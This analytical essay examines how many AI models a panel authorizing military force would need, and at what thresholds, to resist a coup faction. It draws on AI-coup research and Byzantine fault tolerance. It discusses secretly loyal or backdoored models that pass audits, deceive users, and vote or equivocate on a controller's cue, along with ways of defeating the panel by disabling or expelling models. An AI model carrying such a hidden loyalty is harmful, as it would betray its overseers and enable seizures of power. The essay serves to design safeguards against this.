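# Byzantine fault tolerance thresholds for authorizing force with several AI models

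## The proposal to require several AI models to agree before force is used

A k-of-n rule releases something guarded, such as a payment or a weapon, only when at least k out of n separate approvers agree. Applying this rule to armed force, with AI models as the approvers, has been proposed as a safeguard against coups in which a small group uses AI systems in place of soldiers. The values of k and n determine how many of the models such a group would have to control to release force unlawfully or to block lawful force. The problem is to choose values that make both hard. Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem since the late 1970s under the name Byzantine fault tolerance, the design of systems that keep working while some of their parts misbehave in arbitrary ways.

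### Why automation changes the risk of a coup

People who seize a state by force have always needed other people to drive the tanks and run the ministries, and any of those people may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, bases its argument on this dependence. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but notes that even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same.

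Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse an order. If one person controls the weapons, that person needs no supporters. The whole army would not have to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the remaining forces from intervening.

One person might gain command of such machines in several ways. The most obvious is through an open flaw in the command structure. Forethought imagines robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which takes priority, so that in some circumstances they carry out an illegal order. Another way is hacking. The hardest to guard against is a *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks executives of AI companies are the most likely to plant one, though officials,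 senior employees and foreign adversaries could try. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until one of them was used in the army's drones.

This argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. In April 2025 Forethought judged that developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, though it expects detection to improve too. The need for several models depends largely on whether concealment or detection improves faster. If auditors could reliably find hidden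 loyalties, one well-audited model might be enough, since requiring several to agree is meant to guard against loyalties that an audit misses.

### Dividing control over force

Rulers have long guarded against disloyal armies by keeping a palace guard, an armed police force or a militia outside the army's command, so that no one group could use the state's weapons alone. Anyone plotting a coup then faced a second force that might resist. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*, and Forethought cites Erica De Bruin's 2020 book about it, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Counterbalancing divides the weapons themselves, whereas a k-of-n rule leaves the weapons with one body and divides the authority to release them.

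Forethought's proposals for autonomous weapons use both kinds of division. They include two designs for dividing authority. The first keeps the ordinary hierarchy, in which junior officers each command a small group of weapons and a general can command a large force only through subordinates who can refuse. The second lets a large group of weapons act as one body but requires several people to approve its orders first. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

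Forethought wants to divide weapons among several providers of military AI, so that a provider who subverted its own systems would still have too few weapons for a coup. It notes that if every provider designs its weapons with AI from the same project, that project could subvert all of them. It therefore asks that several AI projects supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. It also argues against merging all frontier development into one national project, partly because projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor one another in high-stakes settings. A project with a large lead would have no such monitor.

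Forethought refers to approval by "several people", and by more people for larger changes, but does not specify how many approvals are needed, out of how many approvers, or how many providers would be enough. It also describes the whole set of rules as preliminary. Its approvers are people, so a panel of AI models that votes on orders would combine two of its ideas, multiple approvals and mutual monitoring between projects, and go a step beyond either. In the blog post *AI in Government*, prue (2025) suggests something closer to such a panel, called "ensemble governance", in which several diverse models inform a critical decision, their outputs serve as a check on one another, and a human remains accountable. Those models only advise, and the post gives no threshold either.

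Part of the case for using AI models as approvers comes from Forethought, which would like military AI to judge orders for itself and sometimes refuse them even when a commander insists that they are legal. The same passage gives two good reasons for doubt. People may not trust an AI system with legally or morally complicated cases, and a commander with AI assistance could write a justification careful enough to persuade the systems to help him. A panel of models eases the first worry, because no single model's judgement settles the matter. It does much less about the second if the same justification persuades every model.

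### A panel of seven models

Suppose a government keeps armed drones near its capital and builds them to obey only orders approved by a panel of seven AI models. An order arrives in the defence minister's name to deploy the drones over the government quarter to stop an armed attack on parliament. Each model receives the order and the evidence for it, and decides whether the order is lawful and supported by the evidence. If so, it signs an *endorsement*, which is a vote for one specific order. An endorsement of a deployment until dawn doesn't count towards a month-long deployment. A *gate*, the device or program that counts endorsements, releases the drones once there are enough.

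The number of models entitled to vote, n, is seven here. The threshold, k, is the number of endorsements needed to authorize force, and any set of at least k models is a *quorum*. If k is one, any single model can launch the drones, and if k is seven, any single model can keep them on the ground, so the thresholds of interest are those in between.

A *faction* is a group that tries to use or withhold state force outside its lawful authority, such as the minister and his friends, or three people at an AI company. A *captured* model is one whose votes the faction controls, whether through a loyalty planted in training, a stolen signing key or a hacked server. The letter f stands for the number of captured models that a design is meant to withstand, though the actual number may be higher.

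If the attack on parliament is invented and the drones are there to intimidate the legislature, the faction wants to *force an action* by obtaining k endorsements for an illegitimate order. If the attack is real and the faction is behind it, the faction wants to *block an action* by keeping a legitimate order below k endorsements. A subtler problem occurs when two contradictory orders, such as to protect the assembly and to clear it, each collect k endorsements and different parts of the fleet act on different orders.

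A model can also make an *honest error*, meaning that it votes wrongly even though nobody has captured it. For example, forged video could fool five models at once into launching drones without any of them having been captured. Audits and tight security help against capture, while better evidence and better judgement help against honest error.

The proposal assumes that the gate is secure, since a faction that controls the gate doesn't need votes. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons carry a human-operated off-switch in simple hard-coded logic, so that stopping them does not depend on a neural network behaving well. The same reasoning favours a gate that only counts signatures. The gate must also be able to verify which model produced each signature. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) straight after training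 and checking it regularly. On the panel, this would expose a model that someone had swapped or altered later, but would not detect one that was disloyal from the start. Finally, the panel governs only the weapons behind the gate. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company chief secretly builds his own drone army, which would be outside the panel's control.

### Why a captured model counts as a Byzantine fault

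A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary misbehaviour by a participant in a computer system, including lying and telling different participants different things. It is the worst kind of fault. A crashed machine stops responding, which the others can work around, and a machine with a failing sensor gives wrong answers, but without any plan. The name comes from an allegory by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and his colleagues, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. A traitor can report an attack to one general and a retreat to another. Sending or signing contradictory statements to different recipients is called *equivocation*. A captured model on the panel could equivocate by endorsing both the order to protect the assembly and the order to clear it.

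A model with a hidden loyalty fits this description closely because it is designed to look healthy. It may vote correctly on a thousand routine orders, but that record doesn't show how it will vote on the one order for which somebody planted the loyalty. Its wrong votes are also coordinated with those of other captured models. If five honest models each erred independently on one order in a hundred, all five would err on the same order about once in ten billion orders. Five captured models with one master can all vote wrongly on the order and at the time he chooses. The designer therefore can't rely on an error rate measured in testing and has to ask how many models could be captured, which is the number f represents.

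The assumption is pessimistic, and a design that must survive the worst behaviour may need more models than one that must survive only crashes. A milder assumption would be enough if an attacker could only knock servers offline. But it is risky when a model may have a secret loyalty, because the adversary can choose exactly the behaviour that the assumption rules out.

The best-known rule in Byzantine fault tolerance, that there must be more than three times as many participants as faulty ones, does not, however, carry over directly to the panel. The rule comes from the problem of getting honest participants to agree among themselves when they cannot tell who is lying. If a captured model shows everyone the same false endorsement, such a protocol has no inconsistency to detect. Whether a single gate counting signed votes needs the rule is a separate question. Another is what makes seven models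 separate, since a single act of subversion may capture four of them if one company trained all four.

### What governments require in late 2026

The public American policy documents of 2026 contain plenty on human command and on buying from several vendors, but none requires several AI models to endorse an order. The central document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It places responsibility in the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. It also gives the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The Pentagon had announced agreements the month before with eight AI companies to deploy their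 systems on classified networks, according to the fact sheet published with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

So the models needed for a panel are available, at least on paper. But the memorandum calls for several vendors so that agencies don't depend on any one of them and can keep up with commercial progress. It doesn't mention using one vendor's model to check another's. One clause may even conflict with a panel, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. A panel could be compatible with that clause if its refusals followed the government's own rules, but refusals that a vendor had trained in on its own initiative would be harder to reconcile with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*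 reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Forethought had relied on such limits, written into contracts and enforced by technical means, because a government cannot remove them alone.

The Pentagon's standing rule on human judgement, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a fuller standard into its draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how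 it selected targets. The draft also bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Negotiators were still working on a final version of the bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* appeared. All these provisions concern what a human must be able to do, and a system with one model and one officer could satisfy them all.

Using drones over a capital is a domestic use of force, so different rules apply. Department of Homeland Security policy forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and governmentwide policy. If one official could likewise waive the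 requirement that several models agree, a faction would need only that official's cooperation to bypass it.

Such a rule could still exist somewhere. The June memorandum ordered a classified annex, and American documents are not evidence of what other governments do. At the United Nations, states agreed in September on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), and scheduled a review conference for 16–20 November to consider next steps.

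Meanwhile, the forces that a gate would have to control are growing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. Two weeks later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

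## How many models a faction must capture to force or block an action

There is no official threshold to examine, so the analysis starts with the simplest case: one gate, one order, and a panel whose uncaptured models endorse every legitimate order and refuse every illegitimate one. Real models also make mistakes without any faction's interference, which changes the numbers, but the simple case shows how much protection a given k and n can provide.

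### The two counts

Suppose first that the attack on parliament is invented and the faction wants to send the drones over the government quarter. Every uncaptured model refuses, so only captured models endorse the order. The gate needs k endorsements to open, so the faction must capture k models to force the action.

Now suppose the attack is real and the faction is behind it. All the models endorse the deployment except the captured ones, which withhold their signatures. If the faction controls c of the n models, the order gets n − c endorsements and fails if that is fewer than the required k. The faction must therefore capture at least n − k + 1 models to block the order. With seven models and a threshold of five, it must capture three, which leaves only four endorsements.

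Forcing an action takes k captures and blocking one takes n − k + 1, so the two counts add up to n + 1 whatever the threshold. Raising k by one means a faction must capture one more model to force an action and one fewer to block it. The total rises only when the panel grows, by one for each added model. Each cell in the table lists the number of captures needed to force an action, followed by the number needed to block one.

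| Threshold k | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 7 |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 6 |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 5 |
| 4 | – | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| 5 | – | – | 5 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 6 / 2 |
| 7 | – | – | – | 7 / 1 |

A faction that would be content to either force or block an action will aim for the smaller number in the cell. Under a bare-majority rule, the two numbers are equal when the panel has an odd number of models (two of three, three of five, four of seven). Four models do no better than three by this measure, because adding the fourth raises only one of the two numbers.

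A faction may also be able to block an action but not force one. *The topology of simple games* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of voting rules, calls a group of voters *blocking* if neither the group nor the voters outside it can win. With a threshold of five out of seven, any three or four captured models form such a group, so neither they nor the rest of the panel can send the drones alone. With a threshold of four, this stalemate is impossible because however the seven models split, one side has at least four.

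The top and bottom entries of each column are a single endorsement, where one captured model can launch the drones, and unanimity, where one captured model can ground them. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes both extremes in a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, signing cheques is easy, but so is fraud. If all of them must cooperate on each cheque, the arrangement is safe but inconvenient, and Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. The standard compromise was to require three signatures, so that a dishonest executive needed two accomplices.

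Shamir showed how to enforce such a threshold by mathematics alone. The key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1, and each holder receives one other point on the curve. Any k points determine the curve and so the key, while k − 1 points leave every possible key equally likely. But whoever rebuilds the key could use it for any order, so Shamir's signing device has to destroy its copy after each cheque. Signed endorsements suit the panel better because they avoid this risk.

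Requiring only one endorsement and requiring unanimity both become more dangerous as the panel grows. Each added model gives a faction another chance to force action if one endorsement is enough, or to block it if all must agree. If a faction had an independent one-in-twenty chance of capturing each model, it would have a 30% chance of capturing at least one of seven. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) noticed the same effect with confidential data in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. Copying the data to more servers raises the chance that at least one has an exploitable bug, and an attacker needs to compromise only one server to read the data.

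The table is also based on one vote per model. Shamir showed how to give important people more weight, for example by giving a company's president three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and each other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president can then sign alone. If a government gave its own model three votes on a panel with k = 3, a faction would likewise be able to force an action by capturing that model alone.

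### Withstanding captures in both directions

A panel that is to withstand f captures has to meet two conditions. The f captured models must not be able to force an action, so k must be at least f + 1. They must not be able to block one either, so the other n − f models have to reach the threshold without them, and k can be at most n − f. Together these give

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f.

A whole number k fits between the limits only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, or equivalently n ≥ 2f + 1, so the panel must have more than twice as many models as the number of captured models it is meant to withstand.

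Seven models can withstand three captures only if the threshold k is four. They can withstand two captures with any threshold from three to five, and one capture with any threshold from two to six. A designer who is confident that no faction could capture more than two models can therefore choose k to make either forcing or blocking an action harder.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves these bounds in a setting similar to the panel's, where AI validators sign endorsements, rejections or abstentions on proposed changes to computer infrastructure. Its theorems also allow for validators that err without being captured. With those allowances set to zero, the condition for stopping an invalid change becomes k > f, and the condition for letting a valid one through becomes k ≤ n − f. The paper is a preprint, but its proofs are a few lines of counting that readers can check by hand.

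Older work gives the same number. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 pieces for a key, because the owner can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover it, while a thief with k − 1 pieces cannot. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a tutorial on running copies of one program on several machines, Schneider requires 2t + 1 copies to outvote t that misbehave arbitrarily. These results use the same arithmetic in different settings, so their agreement adds no independent evidence that a panel would work.

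Schneider's tutorial shows that t + 1 copies are enough if a faulty machine always stops and the others can detect that it has stopped, because any answer that arrives is then correct. On the panel, this would mean n = f + 1 and a threshold of one. The other f models are needed only because a captured model may endorse an illegitimate order.

Yin and colleagues explain why the figure is not the better-known 3f + 1. They divide a fault-tolerant service into two groups of machines. One group agrees on the sequence in which to handle requests and needs 3f + 1 members to withstand f faults. The other carries out the requests in that sequence and needs only 2g + 1 members to withstand g faults. A gate deciding on a single order resembles the second group because it has no sequence to agree on. If a faction can try to get two contradictory orders authorized, the resemblance ends and a stricter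 condition applies.

If a faction captures more than f models, the choice of k determines which protection fails first. With seven models and k = 4, a faction that captures four can both force and block action. With k = 5, it can block action with three models but needs five to force it. People who fear a coup more than a failed defence therefore have reason to prefer k = 5.

A faction can capture models gradually over years, as long as it controls enough of them on the day of the vote. Shamir suggested changing the pieces of a key often, so that a thief cannot combine pieces stolen at different times. Replacing the models' signing keys would similarly make previously stolen keys useless. It would not remove a loyalty planted in training, because the disloyal model would misuse its new key too.

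The counts also depend on the gate. Schneider argues that a system cannot be fault-tolerant if its output depends on a single voter, the component that combines the copies' answers, because its failure can prevent the correct result. He proposes duplicating the voter together with the device it drives, as in an aircraft wing flap that always moves in the direction chosen by the majority of its actuators. For drones, the equivalent would be a gate in every drone, so that a broken or hacked gate affects only one of them. But separate gates can receive different sets of endorsements, which makes contradictory orders a practical concern.

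### Unequal tolerances

A government might fear an unlawful deployment more than a failed lawful one, or the reverse. Let a be the number of captures that the panel should withstand against forcing, and b the number against blocking. The first requirement is k ≥ a + 1 and the second is k ≤ n − b, so the panel needs

n ≥ a + b + 1.

If a faction must be unable to force an action with four captured models or block one with two, the system needs seven models, with k = 5. Lowering the blocking tolerance to one capture reduces the total to six. When the two tolerances are equal (a = b = f), the total is again 2f + 1.

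At a single gate, then, withstanding one more captured model takes the same number of extra models whether the faction wants to force an action or block one. Most systems in the literature on Byzantine faults lack this symmetry. *Pirateship* (2026) describes a ledger, a record that several machines maintain together, and finds that withstanding one more compromised machine takes twice as many extra machines to keep the ledger running as to keep it correct. Any two groups of machines that can write to the ledger must have a trustworthy machine in common, or they could write contradictory entries. If u of the N machines may be unavailable, a group can have at most N − u members, and two such groups may share as few as N − 2u. This overlap must exceed the number of compromised machines, so N must grow by two each time u grows by one. A gate deciding on one order needs only one group of endorsers,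 so it doesn't need this overlap.

Fault tolerances quoted for blockchains can mislead someone designing a panel of models. According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), a voting threshold of about five ninths keeps participants in agreement only while fewer than one ninth of them are deceitful, though it can tolerate nearly four ninths being silent. At a single gate with the same threshold, a faction would have to capture about five ninths of the models to force an order. The blockchain's one-ninth limit is much lower because deceitful participants in a blockchain can lead honest ones to contradictory decisions.

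Enlarging the panel raises a + b, but it also gives the faction more models to attack. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in clusters of ordinary servers. A seven-machine cluster tolerates one more failure than a smaller one, but the extra machines also make a failure more likely, which cancels part of the gain. How much of the gain a panel would lose depends on how hard each added model is to capture, so a weak seventh model may add less protection than the formula suggests.

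### Silent and disabled models

To force an action, a faction needs false endorsements, which require captured models or their keys. It can block an action without influencing how any model votes, because it only has to stop endorsements from arriving. It could cut a data link, attack a server or delay a message past the deadline. It might even be able to do this legally, for example if a minister suspends one supplier's contract shortly before the coup.

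He and Yu count abstentions and timeouts as lost support, along with mistaken refusals. If a faction has captured c models and disabled s others, a legitimate order fails once c + s reaches n − k + 1. When five of seven models must approve (k = 5, n = 7), disabling three is enough to block the order without capturing any. Forcing an action still requires capturing k models, because the disabled models would have refused an illegitimate order anyway. A high threshold therefore protects better against a coup that needs to use the drones than against one that needs them grounded.

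Ordinary outages have the same effect. If u uncaptured models may be out of service at once, the remaining uncaptured models must reach the threshold on their own, so k can be at most n − f − u. The size condition rises to n ≥ 2f + u + 1. A panel of seven that must withstand two captures with one model down for maintenance can use a threshold of three or four, but not five, because only four honest models would be working.

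These thresholds apply when the gate treats silence as refusal. Schneider describes elections in which a voter who sends nothing by a fixed time has cast a default vote, which saves messages. If the panel's default were endorsement, perhaps to keep a slow model from delaying an urgent defence, a faction could force an order by disabling k models before they could object, without capturing any. Treating silence as refusal makes blocking easier, but it means a faction must capture k models to force an order.

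### Counting over the whole panel

Counting only the models that respond would keep outages from paralysing the panel, but it would also let a faction win votes by taking other models offline. Suppose the rule is a majority of those responding, and a faction has captured two of seven models. With every model online, the faction loses five to two. If it takes four of the uncaptured models offline, it wins the next vote two to one. A threshold of four out of the full seven would prevent this, because the faction would still have only two endorsements.

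A faction that has captured c of n models wins a majority of those responding once it has disabled n − 2c + 1 of the others. If it has captured three of seven, it has to disable two. If it has captured only one, it has to disable all six others, and it wins by one vote to none. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If the rule were two thirds of those responding, a faction that had captured two of the seven models and disabled four would still win two to one.

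Computer scientists study this situation as the *sleepy model*, in which participants may go offline and return at any time. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), protocols with fixed thresholds stop working when too few honest participants are online, while protocols that adapt to whoever is online keep working but lose their safety guarantee once more captured than honest participants are online. In the version that *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (2025) uses, the adversary picks which honest participants go offline, so an attacker can cause low attendance.

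*Safe Voting* (2020) makes a similarly pessimistic assumption about elections with abstaining and fake voters. In its proofs, the worst case for safety is that every fake voter supports the change and every honest absentee opposes it. That case closely matches a panel in which a faction chooses which models to disable.

The question has already come up in the Cardano cryptocurrency, which puts some decisions to representatives whose votes are weighted by the currency, or stake, that holders have delegated to them. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) warns that a threshold such as 67% of the active stake gives weak security when participation is low. It lists as an open research question whether an attacker could suppress participation to exploit thresholds that adapt to it. The two-to-one vote already shows that an attacker can do this to a small panel.

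A minimum turnout makes it harder for a faction to force an action, but a fixed threshold protects better. If at least five of seven models must respond and a majority of those responding decides, a faction with three captured models can disable two others and win three to two. With a fixed threshold of four approvals, it would need to capture four models.

The same reasoning applies to removing models permanently. Under Schneider's condition for a system that replaces broken machines, working members must always make up more than half the membership. Removing a faulty member makes this condition easier to meet, while removing a healthy one makes it harder. If two of seven models are captured, expelling both leaves five sound models, but expelling three sound ones leaves two sound and two captured, so the sound models no longer have a majority. A faction that could declare models defective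 could therefore easily get around the threshold. Changes to the membership, or to k itself, should need at least as many endorsements as force does.

### Starting and halting

An order to stop drones that are already flying is also an action, and it needs its own threshold, h. If k = h = 5 on a panel of seven, three captured models can prevent a halt. The faction could wait for a real emergency in which the honest models endorse a deployment until dawn, then refuse to recall the drones when the emergency ends at nine in the evening. The drones would stay over the legislature all night, even though three captured models could not have authorized the deployment on their own.

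To block a halt, a faction must keep it below h endorsements, which requires capturing n − h + 1 models. With n = 7 and h = 3, the faction needs five captures to block a halt, the same number it needs to start force unlawfully.

The general rule follows from two requirements. Preventing a halt should be at least as hard as forcing a start, so n − h + 1 must be at least k, which means that h can be at most n − k + 1. The other requirement is that models outvoted on the original order should not be able to undo it immediately. When an order passes, at most n − k models have refused it, so h must be larger than n − k. The only whole number that meets both requirements is

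h = n − k + 1.

Voting theorists call these two rules *dual*. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) defines the dual of a rule as the one under which a group wins exactly when everyone outside the group would lose under the original. Under a five-of-seven rule, any group of four or fewer loses, so any three models win under the dual.

The same threshold applies if the panel must keep renewing its approval. If the drones need five fresh endorsements every hour to continue, they stop as soon as three models fail to endorse. Schneider describes a similar safeguard for computers that share a resource. A computer's right to use the resource expires after a fixed time, because nothing can distinguish a crashed holder from a slow one.

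If models lose contact, the drones keep flying under a system of halt orders but are grounded under a system of renewals. With halt orders, a faction can keep the drones flying by cutting the links to five honest models, since a halt can then no longer get the three endorsements it needs. With renewals, cutting those links would ground the drones within the hour. But cutting only three links would also ground them, which might be what a faction behind a real attack wanted.

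If halting is easy, more halts will be unjustified. With h = 3, a faction that captures three models can stop a lawful defence. It would need no more than three to block the defence at the start, but by halting it later, the faction can choose the worst moment and then use the same three models to prevent the five endorsements needed to restart. Three uncaptured models could also stop the defence if they assess the situation incorrectly.

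Engineers of industrial shutdown systems accept a similar drawback. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a pipeline with two emergency valves. The pipeline stays open in an emergency only if both valves fail to close, but it shuts down needlessly if either one closes by mistake. They conclude that the safer such a system is, the more prone it is to false alarms. A needless shutdown usually leaves a plant in a safe state, but drones that stop defending parliament leave it exposed to the attackers. If h were one, a faction would have to capture all seven models to prevent a halt, but a single captured or mistaken model could end any lawful defence.

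## Why Byzantine agreement needs more than three times as many participants as faults

If every drone carries its own gate, a captured model can endorse one order to half the fleet and the opposite order to the other half. Two gates may then count their endorsements correctly and still act on different orders. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s when they tried to build computers reliable enough to fly aircraft, and their work led to the rule that n must be more than three times f.

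### Three clocks on an aircraft

In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a Californian research institute, for an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, as SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance* recounts. The resulting design, SIFT, ran each critical task on several processors and usually took a two-out-of-three vote on the results. The processors had to keep nearly the same time, so each regularly corrected its clock by comparing it with the others. In the traditional method, each processor sets its clock to the median of the readings it gets.

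*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) shows how one faulty clock out of three defeats this method. Suppose clocks A and B are good, and A reads slightly earlier than B. The faulty clock, C, sends A a time just earlier than A's and sends B a time just later than B's. From earliest to latest, the order is then C, A, B for A, and A, B, C for B. Each good clock is in the middle of the readings it receives and makes no correction, so the two drift apart until the system fails.

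A clock can do this by accident, for example by sending a weak pulse that two detectors register at different times. The designers still planned for the worst behaviour they could imagine, because they would not let the aircraft depend on a condition whose probability they could not quantify. For SIFT they devised a different method, which works whenever there are more than three times as many clocks as faulty ones, so four clocks can tolerate one fault.

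The proof followed in Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. According to Lamport's later note on that paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. A former Boeing engineer told Lamport in 1997 that the company's airliner designers learned of the problem only after 1986, and that its military aircraft teams still did not understand it in the early 1990s. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, restated the problem as a story about generals, because Lamport had noticed that problems with a story attract more attention.

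### Three generals and one traitor

In the story, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. A solution must meet two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The generals communicate only by *oral* messages, meaning that a traitor can say anything and a listener cannot prove to a third person what he heard. Every message arrives, the recipient knows who sent it, and he notices if an expected message is missing. To vote, a group can use the same procedure, with each general acting as commander to announce his own vote. All the loyal generals then hold the same list of votes and can apply the same majority rule to it.

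Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander might order both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 might tell Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 again receives "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he must attack here too.

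The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2 with the orders reversed. He has heard "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would hear the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats, though both are loyal, so no procedure can meet both requirements.

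The lieutenants cannot find the liar by questioning each other further. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments about this problem and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous one. In that paper, Pease and colleagues specify the traitor's answers to every possible later message so that the situations remain indistinguishable even after infinitely many rounds.

The result for three generals extends to larger groups. If a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one, with each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor would corrupt only two of the six parts, which the procedure could handle. Since three generals can't cope with one traitor, no such procedure exists. The same argument shows that no procedure lets 3f or fewer generals cope with f traitors. This limit still holds if the generals need to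 agree only approximately, for example by attacking within ten minutes of one another.

### Four generals, message by message

A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Every lieutenant then has three reports of the order, one direct and two second-hand, and obeys the majority. He retreats if there is no majority, and he treats a missing message as "retreat".

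Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, while Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hear "attack" from the commander and from each other, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. Both follow the majority and attack. With only three generals, a loyal lieutenant would have one true report and one false one, and no way to tell which was true.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. The table shows what each hears when the commander orders two to attack and the third to retreat.

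| Source of the report | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | attack | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 1 | – | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | – | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | retreat | – |
| Order obeyed | attack | attack | attack |

The lieutenants all end up with the same three reports, though from different sources, so they reach the same decision. Lieutenant 3 attacks even though his commander told him directly to retreat. The lieutenants agree without finding out who the traitor is.

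With more than one traitor, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from one another, and f traitors require f + 1 rounds of messages. The number of messages grows quickly, from nine for four generals with one traitor to 156, over three rounds, for seven generals with two traitors.

### What signatures change

The panel's endorsements are signed, which limits how a traitor can lie. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, and anyone can check who signed it, three generals can tolerate one traitor. When the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant can't produce a "retreat" with the commander's signature, so the loyal lieutenant has no reason to doubt the order he received. When the commander is the traitor and signs contradictory orders, the lieutenants show each other what they received. The same signature on "attack" and "retreat" proves that the commander is a traitor,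 so both lieutenants follow the agreed default.

If several traitors work together, they can try to hide one of the commander's contradictory orders and reveal it to a single loyal lieutenant too late for him to tell the others. To prevent this, everyone who passes on an order adds his signature, and an order needs more signatures in each later round, reaching f + 1 different ones in round f + 1. At least one of these must belong to a loyal general, who would have sent the order to everybody when he signed it.

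This procedure works for any number of traitors, as long as the generals set f high enough. Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, made it practical with a version whose number of messages grows only in proportion to n times f. They also proved that every procedure needs at least f + 1 rounds, whatever kinds of message it uses.

Signatures guarantee only that everyone learns the same thing about what each participant signed. They don't stop captured models from outvoting the others, so a panel that decides by vote still needs n ≥ 2f + 1, which is also the figure Lamport's note gives for systems with signatures. With signatures and reliable timing, seven models could tolerate three captured models even if every drone had its own gate. The gates would share all the signatures they received, wait for the last round to end, and then apply the same rule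 to the same evidence.

### Why signatures are not enough when messages are late

Waiting for the last round makes sense only if there is a known time after which no more messages will arrive. Lamport and colleagues calculate that time from the longest possible transmission delay and the largest possible difference between two clocks. A faction that can jam radio links or overload a network can delay messages longer than the designers allowed for.

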